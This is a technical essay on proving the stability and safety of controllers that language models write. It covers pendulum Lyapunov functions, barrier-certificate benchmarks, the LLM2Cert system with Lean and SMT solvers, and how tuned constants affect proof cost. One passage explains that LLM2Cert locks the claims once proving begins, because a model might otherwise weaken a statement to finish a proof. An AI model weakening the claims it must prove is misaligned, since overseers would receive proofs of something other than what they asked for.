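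The first three properties concern a single call of the program, and the three monotonicity properties compare its outputs for two different inputs. None of them includes the physics of rolling, so none proves closed-loop stability. The top row still implies that the slab can't end up too thin over the whole run if every pass removes what the program commands, and never more than what remains.

The best program broke the force and torque limits 13 times in 81 test jobs, while a simple hand-written controller broke them four times. The audit could not flag these violations because they depend on the physics, and the audited properties restrict only the program's commands. The proofs also hold only for calls that return normally. Tests cover crashes, array indexing and output bounds instead, and for the best program they missed a violation of the thickness property.

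As mentioned in the first section, the best program stalled on unfamiliar jobs. This happened because of a gap between two branches. On a job from 100 mm to 2 mm, the slab reached 5.400015 mm, leaving 3.400015 mm to remove. The next pass could remove at most 3.4 mm, so the branch for the final pass did not apply. The other branch set a reduction of 0.5 mm, but the simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the same state repeated at every pass until the job ended.

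Siboni and colleagues give a one-line property that would have caught the stall: if at least 1 mm remains and the limits allow a 1 mm pass, the program must command at least 1 mm. This works like a Lyapunov condition, with the remaining thickness as the function that must decrease at every pass. Satisfying the property would not prove that the job finishes within 25 passes.

Two faults in the audit appeared only when it ran on all 174 programs. When the translator reached code it could not translate, it kept the old values of the variables involved. The audit therefore treated the reduction as a constant and produced invalid proofs of the thickness property for 63 programs, including the best one. The other fault made 22 safe programs look unsafe. Siboni and colleagues fixed both before producing their final results. A person can check the translation of a one-line formula by eye, but for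 generated code one also has to trust the translator.

### What branches, loops and memory do to a closed-loop proof

Generated programs often contain many if-statements, and each path through them gives one formula on one region of the state space. If the program returns as soon as a test succeeds, as the spacecraft lander mostly does, the number of paths grows only linearly with the number of tests. If separate groups of tests set different outputs, the numbers of choices multiply. The published excerpt of the best steel-rolling program has three settings for the reduction, two for the waiting time and three for the speed, giving 18 paths, plus one for the final pass. A Lyapunov proof must show that the decrease condition holds on every path, assuming the outcomes of that path's tests.

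The boundary between two paths through the program must be analyzed separately, because the output usually jumps there. For example, when the lander leans by 0.1 radians and falls at speed 0.8, the program fires a side engine just above altitude 0.6 and the main engine just below it. A differential equation with such a jump may have no solution in the ordinary sense.

The pendulum from the first section shows this under a two-branch program that applies a torque of −2 if θ + ω > 0 and +2 otherwise. Let s = θ + ω. Near upright, each branch pushes s towards zero, so the state reaches the line s = 0 and stays on it. On that line θ' = ω = −θ, so the state slides along it and converges to upright. This motion requires a torque between −2 and +2, which neither branch applies. The usual remedy, due to the mathematician Aleksei Filippov, is to let the velocity on the boundary be any weighted average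 of the velocities on the two sides.

For a smooth V this costs little. V' is linear in the velocity, so if V' is negative with both branches' formulas at a boundary state, it is negative for every average too. It is enough to prove the decrease on each region with its boundary included. The choice of V matters more than it did before, however. The earlier certificate 1.5θ² + θω + ω² fails here, since at θ = 0.1, ω = −0.1 the branch with torque −2 gives V' = 0.17. Another quadratic works:

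V = θ² + (θ + ω)²,  V' = −2θ² + 2s² + 2s sin θ − 4|s|.

For |s| < 1, the last three terms sum to a negative number unless s = 0, and on the line s = 0 both branches give −2θ². Every set V ≤ c with c below 1 is therefore a region of attraction. The earlier certificate fails even though its value decreases along the sliding motion, so checking both branches at the boundary is sound but can reject a good V. A checker may also reject the program because both branches accelerate the pendulum at upright, so the target is not an equilibrium of either formula.

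Reachability tools also have trouble at this line. When the set of states straddles it, a tool can allow any torque between −2 and 2, which widens the ω range by up to 0.4 in a single time step of 0.1. It can instead split the set and follow each part with its own torque. But a set that slides along the line crosses it at every step, so after 20 steps there may be a million pieces unless the tool merges them, and merging brings back some of the extra width.

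In principle, a tool can verify a loop that runs a fixed number of times by writing out the repetitions, though a loop body with two branches, repeated ten times, has up to 1,024 paths. If a loop instead runs until some error is small enough, someone has to supply a statement that stays true through every repetition and prove that the loop ends. If the loop solves an equation to within a known tolerance, it is simpler to replace it with the exact solution plus an unknown error within that tolerance.

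A program with memory, such as one that estimates speed from its previous reading or adds up past errors, can give different outputs in the same physical state. The physical state alone therefore does not describe the closed loop, so each stored number has to become a state variable, and V has to depend on it. A stored flag, such as "braking" or "landing", needs a separate V for each value and a proof that V does not rise when the flag changes. Alternatively, one can treat a stored number as unknown within proven bounds. This is sound, but the proof then cannot use the information in the memory. In the search run that produced the best steel-rolling program, one of the 18 programs kept a value in a global variable. The audit's translator does not model such values and leaves the outputs that depend on them to testing.

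### Barrier functions from a prompt

If the model writes a formula instead of a program, these difficulties mostly disappear, and the model can supply the certificate as well. *BarrierBench* provides 100 safety problems with one to eight state variables. The model must also design the controller in 68 of them. The method first looks for a similar solved problem to put in the prompt. It tests each proposal at 5,000 sampled states and gives those that pass to SMT solvers. It returns violations to the model, which first adjusts the proposal's coefficients and later changes its structure.

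With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the method solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 for a single prompt. Of the 90, 49 needed only one proposal. The ten failures are strongly nonlinear systems, some of which mix trigonometric and exponential terms. For some, the model found no valid certificate, and for others the solvers often timed out. With the older GPT-4o, the method solved 46 problems, compared with 17 for a single prompt.

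One of the solved problems has four state variables, each with its own input, and a sine in the dynamics. The model proposed B = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4 and a controller whose main terms are −3 times each state variable. Multiplying out gives B' below −21 everywhere on the sphere B = 0, so the proof has a large margin.

The margin is typical of how the problems are built. Of the *BarrierBench* problems that *LLM2Cert* later reused, 18 leave the controller to be designed, and in 17 of those every state variable has its own unbounded input. A controller can then cancel the dynamics and pull the state inwards. A motor with a torque limit, like the pendulum's, cannot do this.

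Two further points weaken the 90% result. The method sometimes replaces a sine or exponential with a Taylor polynomial before calling the solver, and the proof then covers the original system only if the remainder is also bounded. Many of the problems are also closely related, which makes searching for similar solved problems look more useful than it would be on new ones. When *LLM2Cert* removed variants and systems with trivial structure, 32 of the 100 problems were left.

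### How LLM2Cert divides the proof

*LLM2Cert* (2026) keeps the loop of proposal and counterexample, and adds Lean to prove the inequalities that solvers cannot settle. Its benchmark, DynaCertBench, has 105 problems: 80 distinct ones from earlier papers, 11 harder versions of these and 14 new ones with five to ten state variables. The problems cover stability, regions of attraction, safety and constructing sets that trajectories never leave. Each problem requires the exact property, without excluding a ball around the target, substituting Taylor polynomials or allowing a tolerance.

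The model proposes a certificate and, if the problem leaves an input unspecified, a controller. A program turns the pair into a list of proof obligations, one for each premise of the relevant theorem, and tests them at 5,000 sampled states. If the pair passes, the model may write proofs but may no longer alter the certificate, the controller or the statements to be proved, because the easiest way to finish a hard proof is to weaken the claim.

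Each obligation then takes one of two routes:

- Polynomial obligations go to SMT solvers, which have 30 seconds each. For the others, a language model chooses between the solvers and Lean. A few have no solver encoding at all, such as the claim that V grows without bound in every direction, and these go straight to Lean.
- An "unsat" answer settles the obligation. A genuine counterexample rejects the candidate and goes back to the model that proposed it. If the solvers time out or return "delta-sat", the obligation moves to Lean.

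The model writes a proof in Lean, and the system compiles it. If compilation fails, the model receives the error type, its location and the open goal. When the proof cites a lemma that does not exist, the system searches Lean's mathematical library and adds the closest matches to this feedback. The model has six rounds and 15 minutes per obligation. An audit rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or an extra axiom. If no proof succeeds, the system returns the diagnostics for use in the next candidate. Each run is limited to five candidates and 40 minutes.

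The theorems that lead from the inequalities to stability or safety are also proved in Lean. Like Doll and Shames's library, they assume that a unique trajectory exists for all time. They also assume that V has a continuous derivative. They require the closed loop to be at rest at the target and to have an ordinary solution, and the sliding pendulum meets neither condition. The benchmark also leaves out systems whose state jumps. *LLM2Cert* therefore covers formulas but not the branching programs of the search methods above.

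### One certificate from proposal to proof

The paper follows a single problem through the system:

x₁' = x₂ + u₀,  x₂' = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

Both inputs must stay between −1 and 1. Trajectories start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). After a first answer that failed only because of its format, the model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,  u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²),  u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

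The signs here are the reverse of those used earlier, so B must be at least zero on the starting set, negative on the unsafe set, and increasing wherever it is zero. Three of the four obligations are easy, and the solvers cvc5 and Z3 settled them. The fraction z/(1 + z²) never exceeds 1/2 in absolute value, so the inputs use at most half their range. B is at least 0.64 on the starting set and below −2.3 on the unsafe disc, which is at least 1.83 from the origin.

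The remaining obligation is B' > 0 on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. It contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal does, but it needs bounds on every variable, and the problem is posed on the whole plane. That left cvc5, which reached its 30-second limit. Lean accepted the model's third attempt, after one proof with a wrong lemma name and one with a lemma applied in the wrong way. The argument fits in a few lines:

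B' = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle both squares are at most 1, so the two fractions are at least x₁² and x₂² and add up to at least 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most 1/2 in absolute value, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is not negative, so B' is at least 0.3.

A person could also have settled this with a solver. Neither variable exceeds 1 on the circle, and adding those bounds would give dReal a bounded problem with a margin of 0.3, far above the solver's tolerance of 0.001. Replacing cos x₁ with a new variable between −1 and 1 would also work, because it removes the cosine and leaves a problem Z3 can handle. Lean's advantage in this example is that nobody had to notice either trick.

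The example is a weak test of controller design, because the system is already safe with both inputs at zero. In that case the energy x₂²/2 + 0.15x₁² + 0.025x₁⁴ never increases, since its rate of change is −0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂². The energy is at most 0.18 on the starting set and at least 0.675 on the unsafe disc, so no trajectory from the starting set can reach the disc.

### What the 81 successes measure

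*LLM2Cert* verified 81 of the 105 problems, or 77%. The table compares the full system with reduced versions of it.

| Version | From the literature (80) | Harder versions (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The row without feedback counts the runs of the full system that succeeded on the first try, with both solvers and Lean available, which is why it scores higher than the two rows below it.

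The new problems show most clearly why solvers alone are not enough. One is a ring of eight state variables in which each has the rate −3xᵢ plus the next variable times a factor between −1 and 1. The factors contain cosines and fractions, and splitting the whole eight-dimensional space into boxes is infeasible. With V equal to the sum of the squares, the bounds on the factors are enough to prove V' ≤ −4V in two lines. A proof assistant can use such an argument directly.

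The researchers ran each prover alone on the 81 successful certificates to test proving separately from proposing. SMT solvers proved all 41 polynomial certificates, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the 40 that contain sines, exponentials or other non-polynomial terms. Lean proved 30 of the polynomial certificates and 34 of the others. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per obligation increased the number of certificates they proved only from 58 to 59. If a solver has not answered within 30 seconds, it is better to rewrite the obligation or try another method than to wait.

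These 81 certificates are a favourable sample for the combined system, since it had already proved all of them. In this sample, SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations and Lean settled the other 43. The language model that chooses between the solvers and Lean seems unnecessary, because always trying the solvers first would have proved 80 of the 81 certificates and left 26 obligations for Lean.

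The model repaired far more failed proofs when it was given the compiler's messages. Of 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed, it repaired the proof for one when told only that the proof had failed, for 17 when given the raw compiler output, and for 21 when given the sorted diagnostics and lemma suggestions.

Five earlier tools could together handle 51 of the 105 problems. By their own standards they solved 19, while *LLM2Cert* solved 40. When the researchers rechecked those 19 certificates against the exact conditions, eight failed. Four of the eight ended in "delta-sat", and the other four came from a sum-of-squares method whose numerical answers failed the check. Some of these certificates may still be valid, but none counts as a proof. The earlier tools also solved two problems that *LLM2Cert* did not.

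*LLM2Cert* verified eight of the ten problems that *BarrierBench* had left unsolved. It used a newer model, GPT-5.6, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to Lean. In six of its own 24 failures, it never produced a usable candidate, and in most of the rest it ran out of time while Lean proofs were under way.

The overall success rate combines controller design with problems that need only a certificate. By a count of the problem list, 37 of the 105 problems leave an input to be designed, and the other 68 do not. The paper does not report separate success rates for the two groups. Only 14 problems have input limits, and only nine of the 296 proved obligations check that a controller respects its limits, so at most nine of the 14 can be among the successes.

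The instructions to the model also favour the simplest controller that admits a proof, constant or linear if possible, and nothing rewards fast convergence or low control effort. Verdier and Mazo's genetic search does not reward them either, and *BarrierBench* requires only that a controller be safe.

In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025), language-model agents turn a written specification into a convex optimisation problem. A standard solver then returns the controller and a bound on how strongly disturbances can affect the system. The guarantee comes from the optimisation, though the model can still misread the specification. The controller is restricted to a fixed structure, a matrix of gains times the state.

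Someone who already has a high-scoring formula can ask the model for only the certificate. A few of the benchmark's problems have this form, including a pendulum with the fixed torque formula 20 tanh(−23.286329θ − 5.27055ω), whose two gains came from a numerical optimiser. The paper does not report results by problem, so it is unclear whether the system found a proof for the pendulum.

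## What learned constants do to the proof

A learned constant with one fixed value adds little computation to a proof. A solver treats −7.08 much as it treats −7, and the unknowns are still the state variables. The computation rises steeply when the proof must cover every value in a range, because the constant becomes another unknown. Tuning can also ruin a proof that would otherwise need little computation. An optimiser may narrowly miss a value that the proof requires exactly, settle on values for which an inequality barely holds, or choose gains so high that a verifier must divide the problem into very small pieces.

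### One fixed value

Every floating-point number an optimiser returns is an exact fraction, and so is any printed decimal (7.08 is 177/25). Tuning therefore leaves a polynomial closed loop decidable and one with a sine undecidable in general.

Longer constants do take longer to process. Safey El Din and Zhi (2009), in *Computing rational points in convex semi-algebraic sets and SOS decompositions*, restate bounds that Basu, Pollack and Roy published in 1996. Deciding whether J polynomial conditions in n variables have a common solution takes about

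ℓ · J^(n+1) · D^(O(n))

bit operations. Here D is the highest degree, ℓ is the length in bits of the longest coefficient, and O(n) stands for some fixed multiple of n. The question "does any state violate the Lyapunov conditions?" has this form. The length of the constants is a plain factor in the bound, while the number of variables is in the exponent. Three significant figures take about 10 bits and a standard 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, so keeping every digit raises the bound about fivefold. One more state variable multiplies it by J and by a fixed power of D. These are worst-case bounds, and practical solvers often do much better, but for a given plant they rule out an explosion caused by digits alone.

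The same imbalance appears in the bound on the size of a counterexample. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) states that if k polynomial inequalities of degree d in n variables have a solution, one lies within 2^((L + log k)·d^(cn)) of the origin, where L is the coefficient length and c is a fixed constant. Doubling L at most doubles the number of digits in that radius, whereas each extra variable multiplies the number of digits by d^c.

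For an unlimited number of variables, the problem belongs to the complexity class ∃ℝ. Its inputs are strings of digits, so long constants count only as longer input. The standard upper bound was PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a class inside PSPACE. This result does not by itself make any solver faster.

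The number of digits in a constant matters much more when the constant is an exponent or a frequency. A solver for polynomials handles x² directly. If an optimiser changes the exponent to 2.03, the solver needs a new variable y with y¹⁰⁰ = x²⁰³, and the degree rises from 2 to 203. Similarly, sin 2θ equals 2 sin θ cos θ, so a formula with sin θ and sin 2θ is a polynomial in sin θ and cos θ. If sin 2θ becomes sin 2.03θ, the formula has to be written as a polynomial in the sine and cosine of θ/100, and the degree is again 203. It is best not to let the optimiser change such constants, and Verdier and Mazo's grammar prevents this for exponents.

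### A range of values

If the proof must hold for every gain between 1.9 and 2.1, the gain becomes an additional variable and n rises by one. With three polynomials and two state variables, the factor J^(n+1) is 27 if all gains are fixed, 81 if one is given as a range, and 243 if two are.

Finding which gains allow the proof takes more computation than checking a range someone has chosen. In the general theorem that Safey El Din and Zhi restate, k open constants multiply the exponents by k + 1. The same factor is then 729 for one open gain and 19,683 for two. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which cuts the whole space into cells on which no polynomial changes sign, does not separate states from open constants. *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* (Basu, 2014) gives its complexity as (JD)^(2^O(n+k)), which is doubly exponential in the total number of both. *The DEWCAD Project* (2021),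 an effort to speed up the method, takes this doubly exponential complexity as its starting point.

Bosio and colleagues usually tune up to 20 constants. If a pendulum controller had 20 and the proof had to cover a range of each, it would involve 22 variables, the constants plus the pendulum's two state variables. A grid with 50 points per variable would have about 2 × 10³⁷ points.

Much of this cost is avoidable when the constants enter the formula linearly, as gains do. Write the controller as u = k₁φ₁(x) + … + kₘφₘ(x). For a fixed V, V' is then linear in the gains as well. If each kᵢ may differ from its central value by up to rᵢ, the largest V' at a state x is

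V'(x) at the central gains + r₁|φ₁(x)w(x)| + … + rₘ|φₘ(x)w(x)|,

where w(x) is the rate at which V' changes with u. Proving that this one expression is negative covers the whole box of gains without adding a variable. The price is one absolute value per constant, which the solver may have to split into cases. Constants inside a sine, an exponent or a denominator do not allow this shortcut.

### How far the pendulum's gains can move

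The pendulum shows how much room a certificate can leave. Take the controller

u = −(2 + a)θ − (1 + b)ω,

where a and b are departures from the earlier gains, and keep V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω² from the Lyapunov section. As there, ρ = 1 − (sin θ)/θ lies between 0 and 1.217. With s = ρ + a the closed loop is ω' = −(1 + s)θ − (1 + b)ω, and

V' = −[(1 + s)θ² + (2s + b)θω + (1 + 2b)ω²].

A quadratic pθ² + qθω + rω² with positive p and r is positive away from zero exactly when 4pr > q². So V falls at every state if 1 + s and 1 + 2b are positive and

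4(1 + s)(1 + 2b) > (2s + b)²

for every s from a to a + 1.217.

In the first case, the gain on ω stays at 1, so b = 0. The earlier condition then applies with s in place of ρ, so s must lie between −0.618 and 1.618. The whole interval from a to a + 1.217 must fit within that range, so a can be anything from −0.618 to 0.401, and the gain on θ can be anything from about 1.38 to 2.40.

With the gain on θ fixed at 2, the condition holds at a given s for b between 4 + 2s − √(20 + 20s) and 4 + 2s + √(20 + 20s). The upper limit is tightest at s = 0, where it is 8.47, and the lower limit is tightest at s = 1.217, where it is −0.22. Since b is the gain on ω minus 1, that gain can lie between about 0.78 and 9.47.

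When both gains move at once, four checks are enough. At any given state V' is linear in s and b, so its largest value over a rectangle is at a corner. For gains from 1.6 to 2.2 on θ and from 1 to 4 on ω, s runs from −0.4 to 1.417 and b from 0 to 3:

| s | b | 4(1 + s)(1 + 2b) | (2s + b)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.64 |
| −0.4 | 3 | 16.8 | 4.84 |
| 1.417 | 0 | 9.67 | 8.03 |
| 1.417 | 3 | 67.7 | 34.0 |

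The left side is larger in every row, so V certifies every controller in the rectangle. An optimiser can tune the gains within the rectangle without a new proof. The gains can also drift over time inside it, because V decreases whichever pair is in use.

The proof also covers rounded gains. If an optimiser returns gains of 1.98734 and 1.03218, they round to 2.0 and 1.0 at one decimal place, and the proof with V holds for both versions if the motor has no torque limit. With the limit of 2, the certified region depends on the gains, because the formula must stay below the limit throughout the region. For gains of 2 and 1, the region extends to V = 10/7. If each gain may be off by 0.05, the worst pair is 2.05 and 1.05, and V ≤ 1.34 works for every pair in that range. Covering every rounding to one decimal place therefore shrinks the region by about 6%.

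The limits of 1.38 and 2.40 come from V, and the controller itself tolerates much more. For gains k₁ on θ and k₂ on ω, the energy function

E = ω²/2 + k₁θ²/2 + cos θ − 1

has the derivative −k₂ω². If k₁ > 1 and k₂ > 0, then E is positive away from the target and grows in every direction, and LaSalle's principle gives convergence from every state. Replacing the term k₁θ²/2 with the integral of the clipped torque, as in the earlier proof, extends the argument to the motor with a limit. A few lines of algebra thus cover an infinite range of gains that a solver could never search box by box.

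Proof assistants suit this kind of argument. In *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, Tan and Platzer keep the constants of a linearised inverted pendulum as symbols and prove stability for every pair of gains with k₁ > a and k₂ > −b, where a is the gravity constant and b is the friction. With a = 1 and b = 0, these are the same limits that E gives. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise prove their pendulum stable under stated constraints on its parameters and on those of the Lyapunov template. The certificate can also contain the open constant, as in the Lyapunov function (μ + 2)x² + y² that Ahmed and colleagues obtain for a model with a parameter μ. A proof of this kind assumes that the constant stays the same throughout a run, which is not needed when a single V covers the whole range.

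### Equalities that tuning breaks

E works only if its coefficient equals the controller's gain exactly. If someone changes the gain from 2.01 to 2 and leaves 2.01 in E, the derivative becomes −ω² + 0.01θω, which is positive at θ = 1, ω = 0.005. The controller is as good as before, but the proof fails until E's coefficient also changes to 2. V doesn't need an exact match because its conditions hold with a margin.

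Certificates from numerical optimisation often fail in this way. Edwards and colleagues call such methods "numerically sensitive and generally unsound". Ahmed and colleagues tested a numerical learner that, in one case, returned a function with coefficients 1.00066… and 2.99933…, which is not a valid Lyapunov function.

Hand-derived controllers often cancel part of the dynamics exactly. The formula u = −sin θ − θ − ω cancels gravity in the pendulum and leaves a linear system, whose stability is a textbook result. If an optimiser changes the coefficient of the sine to 0.98, the closed loop is no longer linear and that result does not apply. V still proves stability, because with a coefficient c on the sine, the closed loop has the earlier form with b = 0 and s = (c − 1)(sin θ)/θ, and s stays between −0.618 and 1.618 for any c from 0.39 to 2.61. It is therefore worth redoing a derivation by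 exact cancellation as an inequality before tuning the formula.

Some conditions in the proof must hold exactly. For upright to be a resting point, the controller's torque there must be zero, so any offset, such as the 0.27 in the 2021 pendulum formula, moves the resting point away from upright. An offset can also arise when an optimiser separately tunes two constants that should be equal. The terms 0.5 cos θ − 0.5 cancel at upright, but if the optimiser returns 0.5013 and 0.4987, a torque of 0.0026 remains there. Writing the terms as c(cos θ − 1) prevents this because they cancel at upright for every c. It also leaves the optimiser one fewer constant to tune.

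### Thin margins and high gains

An optimiser may choose a constant near the edge of the range in which the proof holds. For the pendulum at a lean of 4.49 radians, where ρ is largest, V' at the least favourable speed is −14.9 when the gain on θ is 2. It is −0.04 when the gain is 2.40 and about +0.4 when the gain is 2.41. The certificate is still valid at 2.40, but a solver with a tolerance of 0.1 may return "delta-sat", and rounding the gain up by 0.01 makes V' positive, so the proof fails.

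Verdier and colleagues suggest building in margin during the search. Their program can keep optimising candidates for robustness after they pass the simulated tests. It can also rank them by robustness and simplicity together, because a simpler formula may give the reachability tool less to over-approximate.

High gains make the proof harder even when the inequalities hold by a wide margin. With gains of 2 on θ and 9 on ω, V still falls everywhere if the motor is unlimited. But with the torque limit of 2, the ellipse on which the motor stays below its limit shrinks to about a thirtieth of its former area. Outside the ellipse, the proof has to account for clipping, and a branch-and-prune solver has to split the states near the limit into pieces narrow enough to fit the strip where the formula is unclipped.

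Reachability tools need shorter steps when gains are higher, because higher gains enlarge the error that a guessed enclosure has to contain. For the linearised pendulum with continuous feedback and gains of 2 and 1, a tool can confirm an axis-aligned box only if the step is shorter than 0.62 time units. With a gain of 9 on ω, the limit is 0.11, so the same horizon takes between five and six times as many steps.

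Solvers with a tolerance have a similar problem. If doubling the gains doubles the slopes, the sample points in the decidability proof by Gao and colleagues must be twice as close together. This requires four times as many points with two state variables and 64 times as many with six. The number of digits in the constants affects only the work at each point, which grows polynomially with that number.

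### Round first, then prove

Tuned constants usually have more digits than the controller needs, and people round them when they publish a formula. Verdier and colleagues report rounding their controllers' parameters from six significant figures to three to save space. Their proofs therefore apply to the six-figure controllers. The printed versions probably meet the specification too, but anyone who copies a formula from the table into a program is using a controller that has not been proved to meet it.

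The car study leaves little room for rounding. The car has to end the manoeuvre with its forward position between 19.85 and 19.90 metres, and the reference path printed in the table, 19.981t − 0.10838t⁴, ends at 19.873 when t = 1. Rounding every constant to three figures would give 20.0t − 0.108t⁴, which ends at 19.892, only 8 millimetres from the edge of the target. The table gives this path to five figures, but it gives one of the aircraft's gains, −0.00023t², to only two, so that gain may be off by about 2%.

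The remedy is to round the constants before the proof. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) describes a loop that rounds the coefficients of a numerical solver's formula coarsely, checks the rounded formula exactly, and tries a finer rounding if the check fails. In one example, the solver's output included the coefficient 8.1145 × 10⁻¹⁴, which almost certainly should be zero. The loop ended with 34y² − 68y − 102 ≥ 0, which is equivalent to (y − 3)(y + 1) ≥ 0.

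The rounding uses continued fractions, which list the best simple fractions near a number in order of increasing denominator. For 2.99933 the list starts 2, 3, 4475/1492, and the jump in denominator from 1 to 1,492 suggests rounding to 3. For 1.00066 the list starts 1, 1516/1515, which likewise suggests 1. Rounding both coefficients of the function that Ahmed and colleagues' numerical learner returned gives the candidate x² + 3y², which a verifier can then check.

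Rounding is always possible if the conditions on the constants are strict polynomial inequalities. By a proposition in Safey El Din and Zhi's paper, a non-empty set defined by such inequalities contains a point whose coordinates are fractions of bounded length. Rounding may be impossible if the conditions include equalities, since an equality such as k² = 2 has no solution that is a fraction.

The thresholds in a proof also need rounding, always towards the safe side. The pendulum's motor stays within its torque limit of 2 when V ≤ 10/7 = 1.42857…. Rounding to the nearest hundredth gives 1.43, where the torque can reach 2.001, so the threshold should be rounded down to 1.42. Using 1.43 would be harmless in this case because V' stays negative well beyond that point, but this can't be proved by arguing that the motor never saturates.

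In practice the work goes in this order:

1. Tie together constants that must agree, and set exponents and frequencies to simple values before tuning.
2. Round the tuned constants to the fewest digits at which the simulated score holds up.
3. Prove the rounded formula, and generate both the program and the published formula from the same stored constants.
4. If someone will retune the controller later, prove a box of constants around the chosen values.

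The range proof in the last step can quickly save more work than it takes. Bosio and colleagues run 100 optimiser steps on each program, and a proof for a box of constants covers every candidate that stays inside it, rather than just one of the 100.

### The evidence on cost

No published study seems to vary the number or precision of a controller's constants while holding its structure fixed. The closest is *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers* (2014), which checks controllers that compute with a fixed number of binary digits after the point. Verification time tended to rise with the number of those digits and with the order of the controller, though the stability checks took less than a second each. The precision applies to every calculation in the controller as well as to its constants, and the test for limit cycles (small oscillations sustained by rounding)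 needs longer input sequences when there are more digits. The study is therefore weak evidence about formulas over the real numbers with long constants.

Other evidence suggests that verification time depends mainly on the number of variables. In *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026), Z3 took 0.01 seconds on a problem of size 3 and about two minutes on each of two problems of size 7. On another system, it checked a neural network with 153 stored constants in under two seconds per query, with three to five free variables in each. The comparison is loose, because the systems differ and only four of the 153 constants were independently trained, but it does show that a formula can contain many constants and still be quick to verify.

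Open parameters have made verification harder, though the size of the effect is unclear. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) covers 23 benchmarks, some with uncertain plants, and attributes harder verification conditions to the uncertainty. The method solved 20 of the 23, in about 42 minutes on average. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of the number of ranged constants. It studies Markov decision processes (models of decisions with random outcomes) with an added parameter, a multiplying parameter, or both left unspecified. The solver MathSAT5 was much faster than Z3 with the added parameter and with both, while Z3 was faster with the multiplying one alone, so the choice of solver can depend on where a constant enters the formula.

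*Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (2021) applies the prover KeYmaera X to systems that switch between modes. For one example, the researchers could not find a Lyapunov function free of numerical errors. In another, the function type caused the failure: the proof needed a 15-term polynomial in place of an exponential, and its convergence part did not finish in reasonable time. Function type also mattered in the *LLM2Cert* tests, where the SMT solvers failed only on non-polynomial certificates.

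The bounds and this evidence make it likely that proofs with learned constants are tractable when the constants are fixed, have few digits and satisfy a strict inequality by a wide margin. The case is weaker for controllers straight from an optimiser, because their gains tend to be high and their margins thin. How much these slow the proof depends on the size of the constants, which the bounds on digits do not capture. An experiment could settle much of this by tuning one formula with and without a penalty on gain size, rounding each version to three, six and sixteen figures, and timing the same proof on all of them.

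## Carrying the proof over to the running controller

The pendulum proofs assume an exactly known mass, no outside forces, perfect measurements and a motor that responds continuously. A real machine meets none of these assumptions. The usual remedy is to add an unknown but bounded term to the equations for each discrepancy and prove the decrease condition for its worst value. In the units used for the pendulum, gravity's torque is at most 1, and one time unit is 0.32 seconds for a pendulum one metre long.

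### Mass and friction

Let m be the true mass divided by the mass assumed in the proof. Gravity's torque and the pendulum's inertia both grow with m, so only the motor's term changes:

ω' = sin θ − (2θ + ω)/m.

This closed loop is the same as one with the assumed mass and gains of 2/m and 1/m, so the condition on gains from the previous section applies. V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω² still decreases on the ellipse V ≤ 10/7 for every m from 0.36 to 1.28. The controller itself tolerates any m below 2. At m = 2, the gain on θ falls to 1 and the motor no longer outweighs gravity.

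Friction proportional to speed adds to the gain on ω, and the proof holds with the same V for friction coefficients up to 8.4. Dry friction, which resists motion with a roughly constant torque, can stop the pendulum wherever |2θ − sin θ| is smaller than that torque. The pendulum is then no longer guaranteed to converge to exactly upright, so the proof has to treat dry friction as a disturbance.

### A disturbance torque of up to 0.1

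Now add an unknown torque d, with |d| ≤ 0.1, to the equation for ω'. Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake (2012), in *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming*, require the decrease condition to hold for every disturbance in a bounded set. For the pendulum the worst d has the same sign as θ + 2ω, which gives

V' ≤ −[(1 + ρ)θ² + 2ρθω + ω²] + 0.1|θ + 2ω|.

Close to upright, the last term is larger than the squared terms, so V can increase there. With ρ = 0, this happens only where θ² + ω² ≤ 0.1|θ + 2ω|, a region made up of two discs of radius 0.112 that touch at the upright position. The largest value of V on these discs is 0.0805, at about θ = 0.137, ω = 0.171. Including ρ lowers this value slightly, and its effect elsewhere is too small to matter.

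V therefore falls everywhere between V = 0.081 and V = 10/7. Every trajectory that starts in the original ellipse, which extends to a lean of 61°, reaches the smaller ellipse V ≤ 0.081 and stays there. In the smaller ellipse, the lean is at most 0.25 radians (14.6°) and the speed at most 0.31. The starting region is unchanged, but the proof now guarantees only that the lean eventually stays within 14.6° of upright, not that it converges to upright.

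A constant torque of 0.1 holds the pendulum at a lean of only 5.7°. The certificate also covers torques that vary over time, and the worst of these pushes the linearised pendulum, starting from rest, to 8.0°. If the torque is constant, centring V on the new resting point proves that the pendulum converges there.

The guaranteed bound on the lean is about 2.54 times the bound on the torque. When the torque bound reaches about 0.42, the inner ellipse fills the outer one, and the certificate no longer guarantees anything. Because d enters linearly, covering its whole range adds no variables, as with the gain ranges.

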